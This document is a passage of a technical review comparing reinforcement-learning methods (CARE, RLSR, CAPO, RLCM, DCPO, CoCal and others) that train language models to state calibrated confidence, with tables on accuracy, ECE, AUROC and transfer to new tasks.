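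Sampling is the most compute-intensive step. Generating 50 responses per question took about 147 GPU-hours, slightly more than a 200-step RLCR run (127 GPU-hours), while generating ten took only 32. Developers can reuse the samples for other methods.

### CARE: rewarding the right side of a threshold

CalibSFT keeps the proper reward and changes where training starts. In November 2026, Rodriguez and Rohrbach instead changed the reward in their method, CARE (Cross-question Abstention Reward Estimation). They argue that a user who accepts only the most confident answers needs those answers ranked correctly but doesn't need exact probabilities. Their main measure is coverage at 5% error, which is the largest share of questions a model can answer, starting with its most confident answers, while keeping at most 5% of the accepted answers wrong.

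CARE pools 384 recent answers, 32 to each of 12 questions, and sorts them by stated confidence. For each of seven error tolerances from 0% to 25%, it finds the lowest confidence threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers within the tolerance. A right answer with confidence q then earns (q − threshold)² if q is above the threshold and loses that amount if q is below it. A wrong answer loses that amount above the threshold and earns it below. The table shows a pool of six answers.

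| Confidence | Outcome | Reward at 0% tolerance (threshold 0.9) | Reward at 20% tolerance (threshold 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Right | +0.0025 | +0.1225 |
| 0.90 | Right | 0 | +0.09 |
| 0.80 | Wrong | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| 0.70 | Right | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| 0.60 | Right | −0.09 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Wrong | +0.16 | +0.01 |

The wrong answer with 0.80 confidence receives a small reward at the strict tolerance, where the user would reject it, and is penalized at the looser tolerance, where the user would accept it. Averaging over seven tolerances gives the model feedback on several parts of the ranking.

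Two further rewards discourage the model from repeating the same few confidence values. One divides the confidence range into 100 bins and is higher for confidences in less crowded bins. The other is higher when fewer answers in the pool have a confidence within 0.01 of the one being scored. The full reward also includes the usual terms for correctness and format, and a Brier term with the same weight as the seven coverage rewards combined.

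The coverage reward is not proper. For a fixed threshold and an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is 2p − 1 times the confidence's signed squared distance from the threshold. The reward is therefore highest at 100% confidence whenever p is above one half, and at 0% whenever p is below it, regardless of the tolerance. The Brier term counteracts this by favoring confidence equal to p. If every threshold were 0.5, the two terms together would make 83% the best confidence for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. CARE relies on the Brier and diversity terms, and on thresholds that move during training, to keep confidences from clustering near 0% and 100%.

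Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems from Big-Math and tested it on new problems from the same source, on MATH-500 and on GSM8K. The table shows averages over the three. The fourth column is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged as the user accepts a larger and larger share of all answers. Lower is better. The classifier is a second model that Damani and colleagues trained to judge the answers of a model rewarded only for correctness.

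| Method | Coverage at 5% error | At 10% error | Area under risk-coverage curve | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only reward | 0.0% | 33.3% | 0.310 | 0.465 | 70.3% |
| Correctness-only plus classifier | 33.6% | 52.7% | 0.128 | 0.782 | 73.7% |
| RLCR | 0.8% | 32.9% | 0.193 | 0.678 | 73.1% |
| CARE | 42.4% | 52.9% | 0.125 | 0.837 | 73.1% |

CARE raised coverage at 5% error from 0.8% to 42.4% with no loss of accuracy, and did slightly better than the classifier without a second model. When trained on HotpotQA, CARE reached 74.7% coverage on new HotpotQA questions, compared with 34.7% for RLCR.

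The jump from 0.8% exaggerates the improvement somewhat. A threshold accepts or rejects all answers with the same confidence together, and RLCR's model mostly stated round numbers. If a third of all answers had its top confidence value and 6% of those were wrong, coverage would be zero at a 5% tolerance and 33% at a 6% tolerance. With a tolerance of 30%, RLCR and CARE both covered about 91% of the math questions. The measure also picks the best threshold after the answers are graded, so a user who had to fix the threshold in advance would probably get less coverage. CARE still ranks math answers much better by the area under the curve and AUROC, which are less sensitive to ties. On HotpotQA, where AUROC rose only from 0.79 to 0.81, ties probably explain more of the jump than they do in math.

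Removing parts of the reward supports this reading:

| Reward | Coverage at 5% error | Area under risk-coverage curve |
|---|---|---|
| Full CARE | 42.4% | 0.125 |
| Without the Brier term | 40.3% | 0.121 |
| Coverage reward for 0% tolerance only | 33.1% | 0.127 |
| Without the penalty for near-identical values | 30.2% | 0.132 |
| Without the reward for uncrowded bins | 20.1% | 0.147 |
| Without the coverage rewards | 16.3% | 0.193 |

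With only the Brier and diversity terms, coverage rose from RLCR's 0.8% to 16.3%, but the area under the curve stayed at RLCR's 0.193. More varied confidence scores break ties, which helps at strict tolerances, but the better ranking came from the coverage rewards. The pool of answers used to compute the thresholds also has to be large enough. With only the 32 answers to a single question, coverage at 5% error was zero.

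The results for Gemma 4 E2B were less consistent. On math, coverage rose only from 0.0% to 0.7% at 5% error, but from 0.0% to 37.7% at 10% error. On HotpotQA, coverage at 5% error rose from 0.0% to 58.2%.

CARE's confidences need not match the probability that its answers are correct, so a user who wants probabilities has to convert them. Rodriguez and Rohrbach fitted a two-parameter curve to 1,000 labeled math examples for CARE and did the same for RLCR. This conversion changes the confidences but not their order. Afterwards, CARE still had a higher ECE than RLCR on math (0.125 against 0.087) but a lower Brier score (0.148 against 0.166), so its better ranking outweighed its worse calibration.

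### RLSR: rewarding rank alone

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, had used the risk-coverage curve as a reward a few months earlier. They argue that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for deciding which answers to accept. Their method, RLSR (Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward), sorts a pool of N answers from least to most confident and gives the answer in position r the weight

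1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1).

The reward for an answer is its weight if the answer is right and minus its weight if it is wrong. With four answers, the weights from least to most confident are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. The most confident answer counts about eight times as much as the least confident because it is accepted at every threshold, while the least confident is accepted only when the user accepts everything. The sum of the rewards is the negative of the area under the risk-coverage curve, up to a constant and a change of scale.

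Unlike AUROC, the area under the risk-coverage curve gives extra weight to the most confident answers. Suppose two of four answers are wrong. If they are the second and third most confident, AUROC is 0.5 and the area under the risk-coverage curve is 0.417. If they are the most and least confident, AUROC is still 0.5, but the area rises to 0.583 because a user who accepts only the most confident answer gets a wrong one.

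RLSR's reward is not proper at all, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. Confidences of 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% earn the same as 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The total reward for the pool is highest when the answers are sorted by their chance of being right. But GRPO credits each response only with its own reward and ignores the effect on the answers that response pushes down the ranking. An answer therefore gains by moving to the top if it has a better than even chance of being right, and to the bottom otherwise. This encourages the model to group its confidences into two clusters more than to rank the answers finely.

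Luo and colleagues report that RLSR gives a substantially better trade-off between errors and coverage than RLCR. Rodriguez and Rohrbach found the opposite when they used the RLSR reward in their own training setup. The area under the risk-coverage curve on math, where lower is better, was 0.217 for RLSR and 0.193 for RLCR, and coverage at 5% error was zero. The two teams trained differently, so RLSR's advantage over RLCR may depend on the setup.

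### Comparing answers to one question, or steps in one solution

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, compare right and wrong responses to the same question. Their method, CAPO, measures confidence by the average log-probability per token that the model gives to its own response. They prove that GRPO with a correctness-only reward widens the average confidence gap between right and wrong responses. But GRPO gives every pair equal weight, including pairs where the right response already has higher confidence, so the average gap can grow while the wrong response still has higher confidence in many pairs.

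CAPO replaces this with the loss −log σ(d/τ), which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss for preference pairs. Here d is the right response's average log-probability minus the wrong one's, and τ is 0.5 or 0.6. With τ = 0.5, a pair in the wrong order (d = −0.5) gets a weight of 0.73, and a pair in the right order (d = 0.5) gets 0.27. CAPO also leaves out right responses to which the original model gives a very low probability, since they may be lucky guesses, and wrong responses to which it gives a very high probability, since they may contain only a small slip. Without this filter, accuracy stopped improving early.

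On the AIME 2025 competition, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CAPO had a within-question AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.54 with GRPO, and was at least as accurate. Better ranking also helped to choose among several responses to the same question, as a method that uses confidence to choose reached 38.3% accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 together with CAPO and 33.3% with GRPO. CAPO does not try to produce calibrated probabilities, since the average log-probability of a text is not the probability that it is right.

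*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo et al., 2026) presents RLCM (Reinforcement Learning with Confidence Margin), which compares confidence at different points within a single solution. A program cuts off the model's reasoning at several points and has the model answer several times from each. A point counts as good if at least half of those answers are right, and bad otherwise. A small network, called the probe, uses the model's internal activations at each point to estimate the chance of success. The reward for a solution is 1 if the final answer is right or −1 if it is wrong, plus a small multiple of the probe's average confidence at good points minus its average at bad ones.

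This margin is linear in confidence, so it is not a proper scoring rule. RLCM trains the probe with the logarithmic score, which is proper, and uses the margin reward only to train the language model. The reward encourages the model to reason in a way that makes good and bad points easier for the probe to tell apart, so that the probe's confidence scores become more informative.

The researchers compared RLCM with GRPO and RLCR on five math benchmarks, starting from a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Average ECE was 0.091 for RLCM, 0.130 for GRPO with a probe and 0.189 for RLCR, with accuracies of 61.8%, 62.1% and 61.0%. RLCR used the confidence score the model wrote instead of a probe, which may explain part of the gap between RLCR and RLCM. In a fairer test, the researchers kept RLCM's probe and cut-off points but replaced the margin with a Brier penalty. ECE with the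 Brier penalty was 0.064 on AIME 2024 and 0.171 on AIME 2025, compared with 0.061 and 0.123 with the margin.

A low ECE could again come from an uninformative constant, so the results of using confidence to weight votes among several solutions are better evidence. Compared with an ordinary majority vote, weighting raised accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8% with RLCM and from 71.9% to 72.3% with GRPO, but lowered it from 68.3% to 67.5% with RLCR.

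## Whether calibration training lowers accuracy

Experiments with RLCR have found effects on accuracy ranging from a gain of about four percentage points to a loss of about 20. The theoretical results also seem mixed. Damani and colleagues proved that RLCR's reward is highest when a model gives its most likely answer and states that answer's true chance of being right, so calibration need not lower accuracy. In March 2026, Ma and colleagues proved that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident.

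### The gradient conflict

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to a model's weights raises some quantity fastest. Ma and colleagues consider many responses to one question. For each response, R is 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong, and φ is its confidence. The average of R is the accuracy t, and the average of φ is the average confidence C. A loss ℓ(C, t) measures how far C is from t.

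The proposition has two main assumptions: C is greater than t, and right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. The inner product of the two gradients is then

−(∂ℓ/∂C) × Cov(R, φ),

where Cov is the covariance. This is negative, so a small step toward either goal works against the other. (The formula measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities of the responses, and it is exact only if the model can adjust each response's probability separately.)

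Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. Its confidence is 95% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong, which averages to 89%. If training raises its accuracy to 60% without changing those two confidence levels, its average confidence rises to 91%, even though 89% was already far too high for a model with 40% accuracy. The model could lower its average confidence by giving more wrong answers, since it is less confident in those.

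But the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks in this example, from 49 points to 31. The proof misses this because it treats accuracy as a fixed target when it differentiates the calibration loss. If the target can move, the inner product for the squared loss (C − t)² becomes

2(C − t) × (t(1 − t) − Cov(R, φ)),

which is never negative for an overconfident model, because confidences lie between 0 and 1. The proposition therefore best describes rewards that compare confidence with a fixed target.

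RLCR's reward instead compares each confidence with the correctness of that same answer. At confidence q, the Brier term alone gives a right answer 2q − 1 more than a wrong one. This difference is positive above 50%, where an overconfident model's stated confidences mostly fall, so the calibration term adds to the incentive to be right. Below 50%, the term rewards wrong answers more, and as q approaches zero it nearly cancels the bonus for correctness. If RLCR lowers accuracy, the loss should therefore appear mainly on hard questions.

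Even where the gradients conflict, the best model can be both accurate and calibrated, because the proposition describes only a single step and Damani and colleagues' theorem describes the end point. The conflict shrinks as average confidence approaches accuracy, and it disappears if confidence is unrelated to correctness, as is nearly true of many models after correctness-only training. The model in the example could state 40% for every answer, which would correct its average confidence without changing any answer.

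Training may still not reach that end point, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes RLCR as encouraging calibration without guaranteeing it.

### DCPO: separate rewards for answers and confidence

Ma and colleagues' remedy is Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO). The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. For each response, DCPO updates the reasoning and answer tokens using an advantage that depends only on correctness, and the confidence tokens using a separate advantage that depends only on calibration.

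The confidence reward is the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. As in CalibSFT, the target is the average of the response's own correctness and the success rate on the question, measured here as the share of responses in the group that are correct. This share is less noisy than a single outcome. For a question with a 50% success rate, one outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the average of eight outcomes has a standard deviation of 0.18.

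Ma and colleagues also prove that training confidence separately leads to the right average confidence, but they assume a strictly proper scoring rule, and absolute error is not one. Suppose a model has a 60% success rate on a question and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In a large group, the target is 0.8 for the 60% of responses that are right and 0.3 for the rest. Absolute error is lowest at the median target, so the model does best by always stating 80%, whereas squared error would lead it to state the mean, 60%.

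After training on about 40,000 math problems with DCPO, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.8% accuracy on five benchmarks, with an ECE of 0.128. It averaged 60.4% when trained using GRPO with a correctness-only reward, and 56.5% with an ECE of 0.139 when trained using RLCR. The table shows the results of changing parts of DCPO.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Full DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Target uses only the group's share | 60.5% | 0.209 |
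| Target uses only the response's own correctness | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| One combined update for all tokens | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| Training on responses from another version of the model | 56.3% | 0.223 |

Combining the updates lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled the ECE, which is the most direct evidence for separating them. But separation alone makes the third row hard to explain, because changing the confidence target lowered accuracy by two points even though the confidence reward is never applied to the answer tokens. Either the difference is noise or the confidence updates affect the answers through shared weights.

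### The cost of writing a confidence

Ma and colleagues highlight the AIME 2024 competition, where RLCR scored 32.8% and GRPO 40.0%, but the full results are less one-sided. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference there is about two problems.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | AMC 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, answer only | 90.4% | 42.5% | 29.2% | 76.1% | 63.9% | 60.4% |
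| GRPO, also stating confidence | 88.0% | 40.0% | 28.3% | 72.0% | 58.9% | 57.4% |
| RLCR | 90.2% | 32.8% | 24.1% | 75.0% | 60.5% | 56.5% |

When both models state a confidence, RLCR is more accurate than GRPO on three of the five benchmarks but less than one percentage point behind on average. It is less accurate only on the two AIME competitions, the hardest of the five, as expected from its weak incentive on hard questions. The average gives each AIME competition as much weight as the 500 problems of MATH-500. If every problem counts equally, RLCR gets about 81% right, compared with 80% for GRPO with stated confidence and 83% for GRPO without it.

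Asking the GRPO model to state its confidence lowered its average accuracy from 60.4% to 57.4%. Ma and colleagues had trained it without that request, so the format was new to it, while they trained RLCR and DCPO with the request. The 57.4% is therefore too low a baseline for RLCR, and the 60.4% comes from an easier task. RLCR's accuracy is 3.9 points below the 60.4%, but this experiment can't show how much of that difference comes from the reward. That would require a comparison with a model trained for correctness alone with the confidence format in its prompts. DCPO's accuracy of 60.8% suggests that a model can learn the format without losing accuracy.

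Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA results also allow the effect of the prompt format to be separated from that of the reward. Their correctness-only model was right 63.0% of the time with its usual prompt and 62.3% with RLCR's prompt, while RLCR itself was right 62.1% of the time. The prompt format therefore accounts for 0.7 points of RLCR's 0.9-point loss, leaving 0.2 points for the reward.

Ma and colleagues found larger accuracy losses with RLCR in other settings. On three coding benchmarks, it averaged 48.2% accuracy, compared with 51.4% for GRPO and 51.5% for DCPO. The gap was 5.3 points on one set of difficult problems and 1.3 points on an easy set that GRPO mostly solved. With Qwen3-14B on math, RLCR averaged 59.8% and GRPO 64.3%.

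### A second run of the comparison

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, trained the same model on the same collection of math problems and used the same five benchmarks. They also tested their own method, CoCal, which leaves GRPO's correctness reward unchanged. A small separate network takes the model's internal activations for each training response as input and learns, with a squared-error loss, to predict whether the answer is right.

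| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with CoCal | 63.8% | 0.096 | 0.896 |
| GRPO, stating confidence | 60.2% | 0.339 | 0.723 |
| DCPO | 58.8% | 0.139 | 0.831 |
| RLCR | 53.9% | 0.105 | 0.857 |

Asking for a confidence again lowered GRPO's accuracy by more than three points, and by nearly 12 on AMC 2023. This time RLCR scored 6.3 points lower on average than GRPO with stated confidence, and it kept its accuracy only on MATH-500, the easiest benchmark. DCPO, which had matched GRPO in Ma and colleagues' experiment, was five points behind it here and 1.4 behind when GRPO also stated a confidence. Separating the updates by token evidently doesn't always protect accuracy.

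CoCal protects accuracy because its small network has separate weights and cannot change the model's answers. Training the network took about 15 seconds, not counting the model's own training. However, users need access to the model's activations, and the model's own stated confidence doesn't improve.

The losses did not extend to factual questions. After the same training on math, the GRPO, DCPO and RLCR models each correctly answered 31% to 32% of questions from five factual datasets.

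The optimizer is one likely cause of RLCR's poor results in these two studies. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation drives confidences toward 0 and 1, and Damani and colleagues removed it. Ma and colleagues and Ni and colleagues both describe GRPO with the division, and both found extreme confidences with RLCR. In Ni and colleagues' test on AMC 2024, more than 99% of RLCR's confidences fell in the lowest or highest bin. A right answer with near-zero confidence earns almost nothing under RLCR, so a model that has learned to write zero on hard problems gains little reward by solving them.

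### Blockwise advantage estimation

A comparison without division by the standard deviation supports this explanation. In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) give each block of text its own reward and advantage. As in DCPO, the correctness reward trains the solution and the calibration reward trains the confidence, but here the calibration reward also trains the analysis that precedes the confidence. They subtract a baseline without this division for both their own method and RLCR.

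The main concern is that a confidence could look good against the group's average just because other answers in the group were wrong. Under the Brier score, 60% confidence in a right answer earns −0.16, while 90% confidence in a wrong one earns −0.81. The method therefore compares confidences in right answers only with each other, and does the same for wrong answers.

The table shows accuracy for the two methods.

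| Model | Benchmark | RLCR | Separate blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 68.7% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | MATH-500 | 75.0% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | GSM8K | 88.9% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | AIME 2023–25 | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 78.6% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 89.8% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2023–25 | 11.9% | 12.9% |

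Separating the blocks made no consistent difference to accuracy, even on AIME. If RLCR's combined reward inherently harmed the answers, the separate version should have been clearly more accurate. But the study has no model trained only for correctness, so both methods could have lost some accuracy compared with such a model. Its models also differ from the Qwen3 models in the other two studies.

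Training a model's confidence block can lower its accuracy, because the same weights also produce its answers. When the researchers used the group's average as the baseline for the confidence block, the 7B-Instruct model scored 82.4% on GSM8K, a test of school math, which was seven points lower than with the better baseline. The change affected only the updates to the confidence block.

Separate blocks do make the logarithmic score safer to use. When Pavlenko and colleagues added that score to a single combined reward, the model often learned to refuse and state near-zero confidence. When they confined the score to the confidence block, the 7B base model reached 69.7% on MATH-500 after 512 training steps and 76.7% after 1,024. It learned more slowly than with the Brier score but showed no sign of learning to refuse.

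### Adjusting the probability of the answer itself

Some methods use the model's own probabilities as its confidence, so the model doesn't have to write out a confidence estimate. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions and content moderation. The model reasons and then gives its decision as a single token, and the probability of that token is its confidence.

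They found that the probability of the decision token contains very little information. It was above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of the responses they sampled from untrained Qwen3 models. When they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different option, the decision changed at least 92% of the time, and the model was again almost certain. The decision token copies the conclusion of the reasoning, so reinforcement learning has few well-calibrated responses to select. CalibSFT addresses the same obstacle.

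Yaldiz and colleagues use GRPO on every token except the decision token, which they train with ordinary supervised training. If the decision is right, its target probability is 1. If it is wrong, the target is an equal probability for each option, so the decision still agrees with the reasoning.

These targets leave some overconfidence. With K options and a probability p of being right, the best confidence under these targets is p + (1 − p)/K. For a choice between "safe" and "unsafe", a decision with a 60% chance of being right should therefore get a confidence of 80%.

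Relative to GRPO, ECE fell in all 12 comparisons, which covered three models and four datasets. Accuracy rose in eight and fell in four, with an average gain of 0.3 points. The largest losses were on CommonsenseQA, one of the two training tasks, where Qwen3-4B lost 2.7 points and Qwen3-8B lost 1.4.

In *C²GSPG*, Liu, Wang and Xu (2025) define confidence as the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. They add a logarithmic score of this confidence to the training objective, with weight β. For rewards of 0 or 1, they prove that the accuracy and calibration terms both always raise the probability of a correct response and lower that of an incorrect one.

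This seems to contradict Ma and colleagues' proposition, but the two results use different definitions. In C²GSPG, making a right response more likely is the same as raising confidence in it. Ma and colleagues compare average confidence with average accuracy, so making a right response more likely can raise average confidence even when it already exceeds average accuracy.

Agreement on direction doesn't rule out a trade-off, because a larger β also makes the updates larger. On six math benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, raising C²GSPG's β from 0.01 to 0.5 lowered accuracy from 44.6% to 43.4% and ECE from 0.491 to 0.464. GRPO had an accuracy of 42.8% and an ECE of 0.501. C²GSPG was slightly more accurate than GRPO at every β, but all the models remained extremely overconfident.

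On logic puzzles with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, C²GSPG reached 79% accuracy and an ECE of 0.126, compared with 38% and 0.497 for GRPO. C²GSPG also changes how GRPO weights responses and tokens, so the calibration term may account for little of the accuracy gain. In Ma and colleagues' test on Qwen3-8B, where neither model stated a confidence, C²GSPG was 2.8 points less accurate than GRPO.

### Accuracy across studies

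The table lists changes in accuracy from these and earlier experiments. It omits methods that let the model abstain, because abstaining loses some correct answers by design. With RLEC, the method in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, raising the stated target from 0.1 to 0.9 raised accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%. But abstention rose from 19% to 49%, so the share of all questions answered correctly fell from roughly 55% to 41%.

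RLCR's reward lowered accuracy by at most about two points in the experiments by Damani and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues, which did not divide by the standard deviation. Accuracy rose when Wu and colleagues used the same reward with PPO, which doesn't divide by it either. The largest losses with RLCR occurred in Ni and colleagues' run and Xuan and colleagues' small search agents, which both showed signs of extreme confidences. The optimizer can't fully explain the losses, since Xuan and colleagues' larger model gained accuracy with RLCR. No study has compared RLCR's accuracy on the same model trained with and without the division.

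| Study | Model | Task | Reward or method | Baseline | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | RLCR | Correctness only, RLCR's prompt | 62.3% → 62.1% | −0.2 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Math | RLCR | Correctness only | 72.9% → 72.7% | −0.2 |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | DeepMath, hard | RLCR | Correctness only | 41.9% → 39.8% | −2.1 |
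| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | DeepMath, hard | Logarithmic score | Correctness only | 41.9% → 0.0% | −41.9 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | BeyondAIME | RLCR's reward with PPO | Correctness only | 36.1% → 39.5% | +3.4 |
| Xuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Natural Questions | RLCR | Correctness only | 43.1% → 22.3% | −20.8 |
| Xuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Natural Questions | Margin-separated | Correctness only | 43.1% → 45.5% | +2.4 |
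| Xuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | RLCR | Correctness only | 61.1% → 65.2% | +4.1 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | Logarithmic score, answer fixed | Before training | 63.1% → 63.1% | 0.0 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Math | RLCR | GRPO, answer only | 60.4% → 56.5% | −3.9 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Math | RLCR | GRPO, stating confidence | 57.4% → 56.5% | −0.9 |
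| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Math | DCPO | GRPO, answer only | 60.4% → 60.8% | +0.4 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Math | C²GSPG | GRPO, answer only | 60.4% → 57.6% | −2.8 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Code | RLCR | GRPO | 51.4% → 48.2% | −3.2 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Math | RLCR | GRPO | 64.3% → 59.8% | −4.5 |
| Ni and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Math | RLCR | GRPO, answer only | 63.8% → 53.9% | −9.9 |
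| Ni and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Math | RLCR | GRPO, stating confidence | 60.2% → 53.9% | −6.3 |
| Ni and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Math | DCPO | GRPO, answer only | 63.8% → 58.8% | −5.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Math | C²GSPG, β = 0.01 | GRPO | 42.8% → 44.6% | +1.8 |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Qwen3, three sizes | Multiple choice and moderation | Decision-token training | GRPO | 86.0% → 86.3% | +0.3 |

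## Transfer of learned calibration to other tasks

Most of the results so far come from test questions that resemble the training questions. People ask language models about far more than any training set covers, so it matters whether a model trained to be calibrated on trivia is also calibrated on medicine. On a new subject, its confidence could be too high or too low overall, which raises ECE. Its confidence could also no longer be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which lowers AUROC.

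A model that states 50% confidence in every answer is a useful baseline. It always has an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.25, and its ECE is the absolute difference between its accuracy and 50%.

### RLCR on unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA-trained models on six other datasets, covering obscure facts, common sense, science and mathematics. They tested the math-trained models on HotpotQA and the four non-math datasets. The "always 50%" rows give the scores RLCR's answers would get if every answer had a stated confidence of 50%.

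| Training data | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base model | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| | Correctness-only reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| | Correctness-only plus classifier | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| | RLCR's answers, always 50% | 56.2% | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Math | Base model | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
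| | Correctness-only reward | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| | Correctness-only plus classifier | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| | RLCR after warm-up | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| | RLCR's answers, always 50% | 50.9% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

On new tasks, RLCR had a much lower ECE than either the base model or correctness-only training, and correctness-only training made calibration worse than the base model's. RLCR still lost much of its calibration outside HotpotQA, where its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. It kept its discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other tasks. OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B also had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC on the six datasets with RLCR than with correctness-only training.

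A constant confidence of 50% gets nearly the same average ECE as the HotpotQA-trained model, and more than four fifths of RLCR's improvement in Brier score over correctness-only training. The math-trained model did worse than the constant on both measures, though its AUROC of 0.60 means its confidence still separated correct from incorrect answers somewhat better than chance.

Training the model to imitate uncertainty analyses before RLCR improved calibration on new tasks but reduced accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues read the responses and found that the model often reached the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer tags. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from a formatting habit learned in math training. With the warning, AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62 and ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.21. Part of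 the apparent gain in discrimination may therefore have come from errors that were easy to spot.

### A general lowering of confidence

Most language models start out overconfident, so training that only lowers their confidence would reduce ECE on most datasets without teaching them anything about particular questions. It would also raise ECE on datasets where their confidence was already about right. The results for the HotpotQA-trained models, ordered by accuracy, fit this prediction.

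| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | ECE: base | Correctness only | RLCR | AUROC: base | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

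RLCR's ECE was lowest on TriviaQA, where accuracy was close to HotpotQA's 62%. On CommonsenseQA, RLCR raised ECE from 0.00 to 0.30. Accuracy there was 91%, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.09 of the 0.30, and the model had become badly underconfident. Damani and colleagues point out that correctness-only training looks well calibrated on this dataset only because the model always states high confidence and happens to be right about 90% of the time.

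Assuming the calibration errors on each dataset were all in one direction, RLCR's average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of about 15 points, while accuracy differed by 79 points. In one SimpleQA example, the RLCR model invented a winner for an oceanography award, noted that the name was not well known in the field, and gave 25% confidence. The correctness-only model also gave a wrong name, but with 100% confidence.

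RLCR had a higher AUROC than the base model on all six datasets, including CommonsenseQA, where its calibration got much worse. A general lowering of confidence does not by itself explain the higher AUROC, because it can leave the order of the answers unchanged.

### From trivia to medicine

Bani-Harouni and colleagues found a similar split with Rewarding Doubt, which holds the answer fixed and scores the model's confidence in it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA and tested it on two multiple-choice datasets, CommonsenseQA and MedQA, which contains medical exam questions.

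| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Before training | 50.7% | 0.448 | 0.508 |
| | Trained probe | 50.5% | 0.210 | 0.551 |
| | Rewarding Doubt | 51.6% | 0.115 | 0.665 |
| CommonsenseQA | Before training | 68.6% | 0.282 | 0.543 |
| | Trained probe | 71.1% | 0.482 | 0.537 |
| | Rewarding Doubt | 71.6% | 0.293 | 0.639 |

ECE fell by about three quarters on MedQA but hardly changed on CommonsenseQA, where the confidence intervals overlap. The kind of error on CommonsenseQA probably did change. The model was overconfident before training. After training, its ECE exceeded 0.284, the most that overconfidence alone could produce at that accuracy, so it must have been underconfident on some answers.

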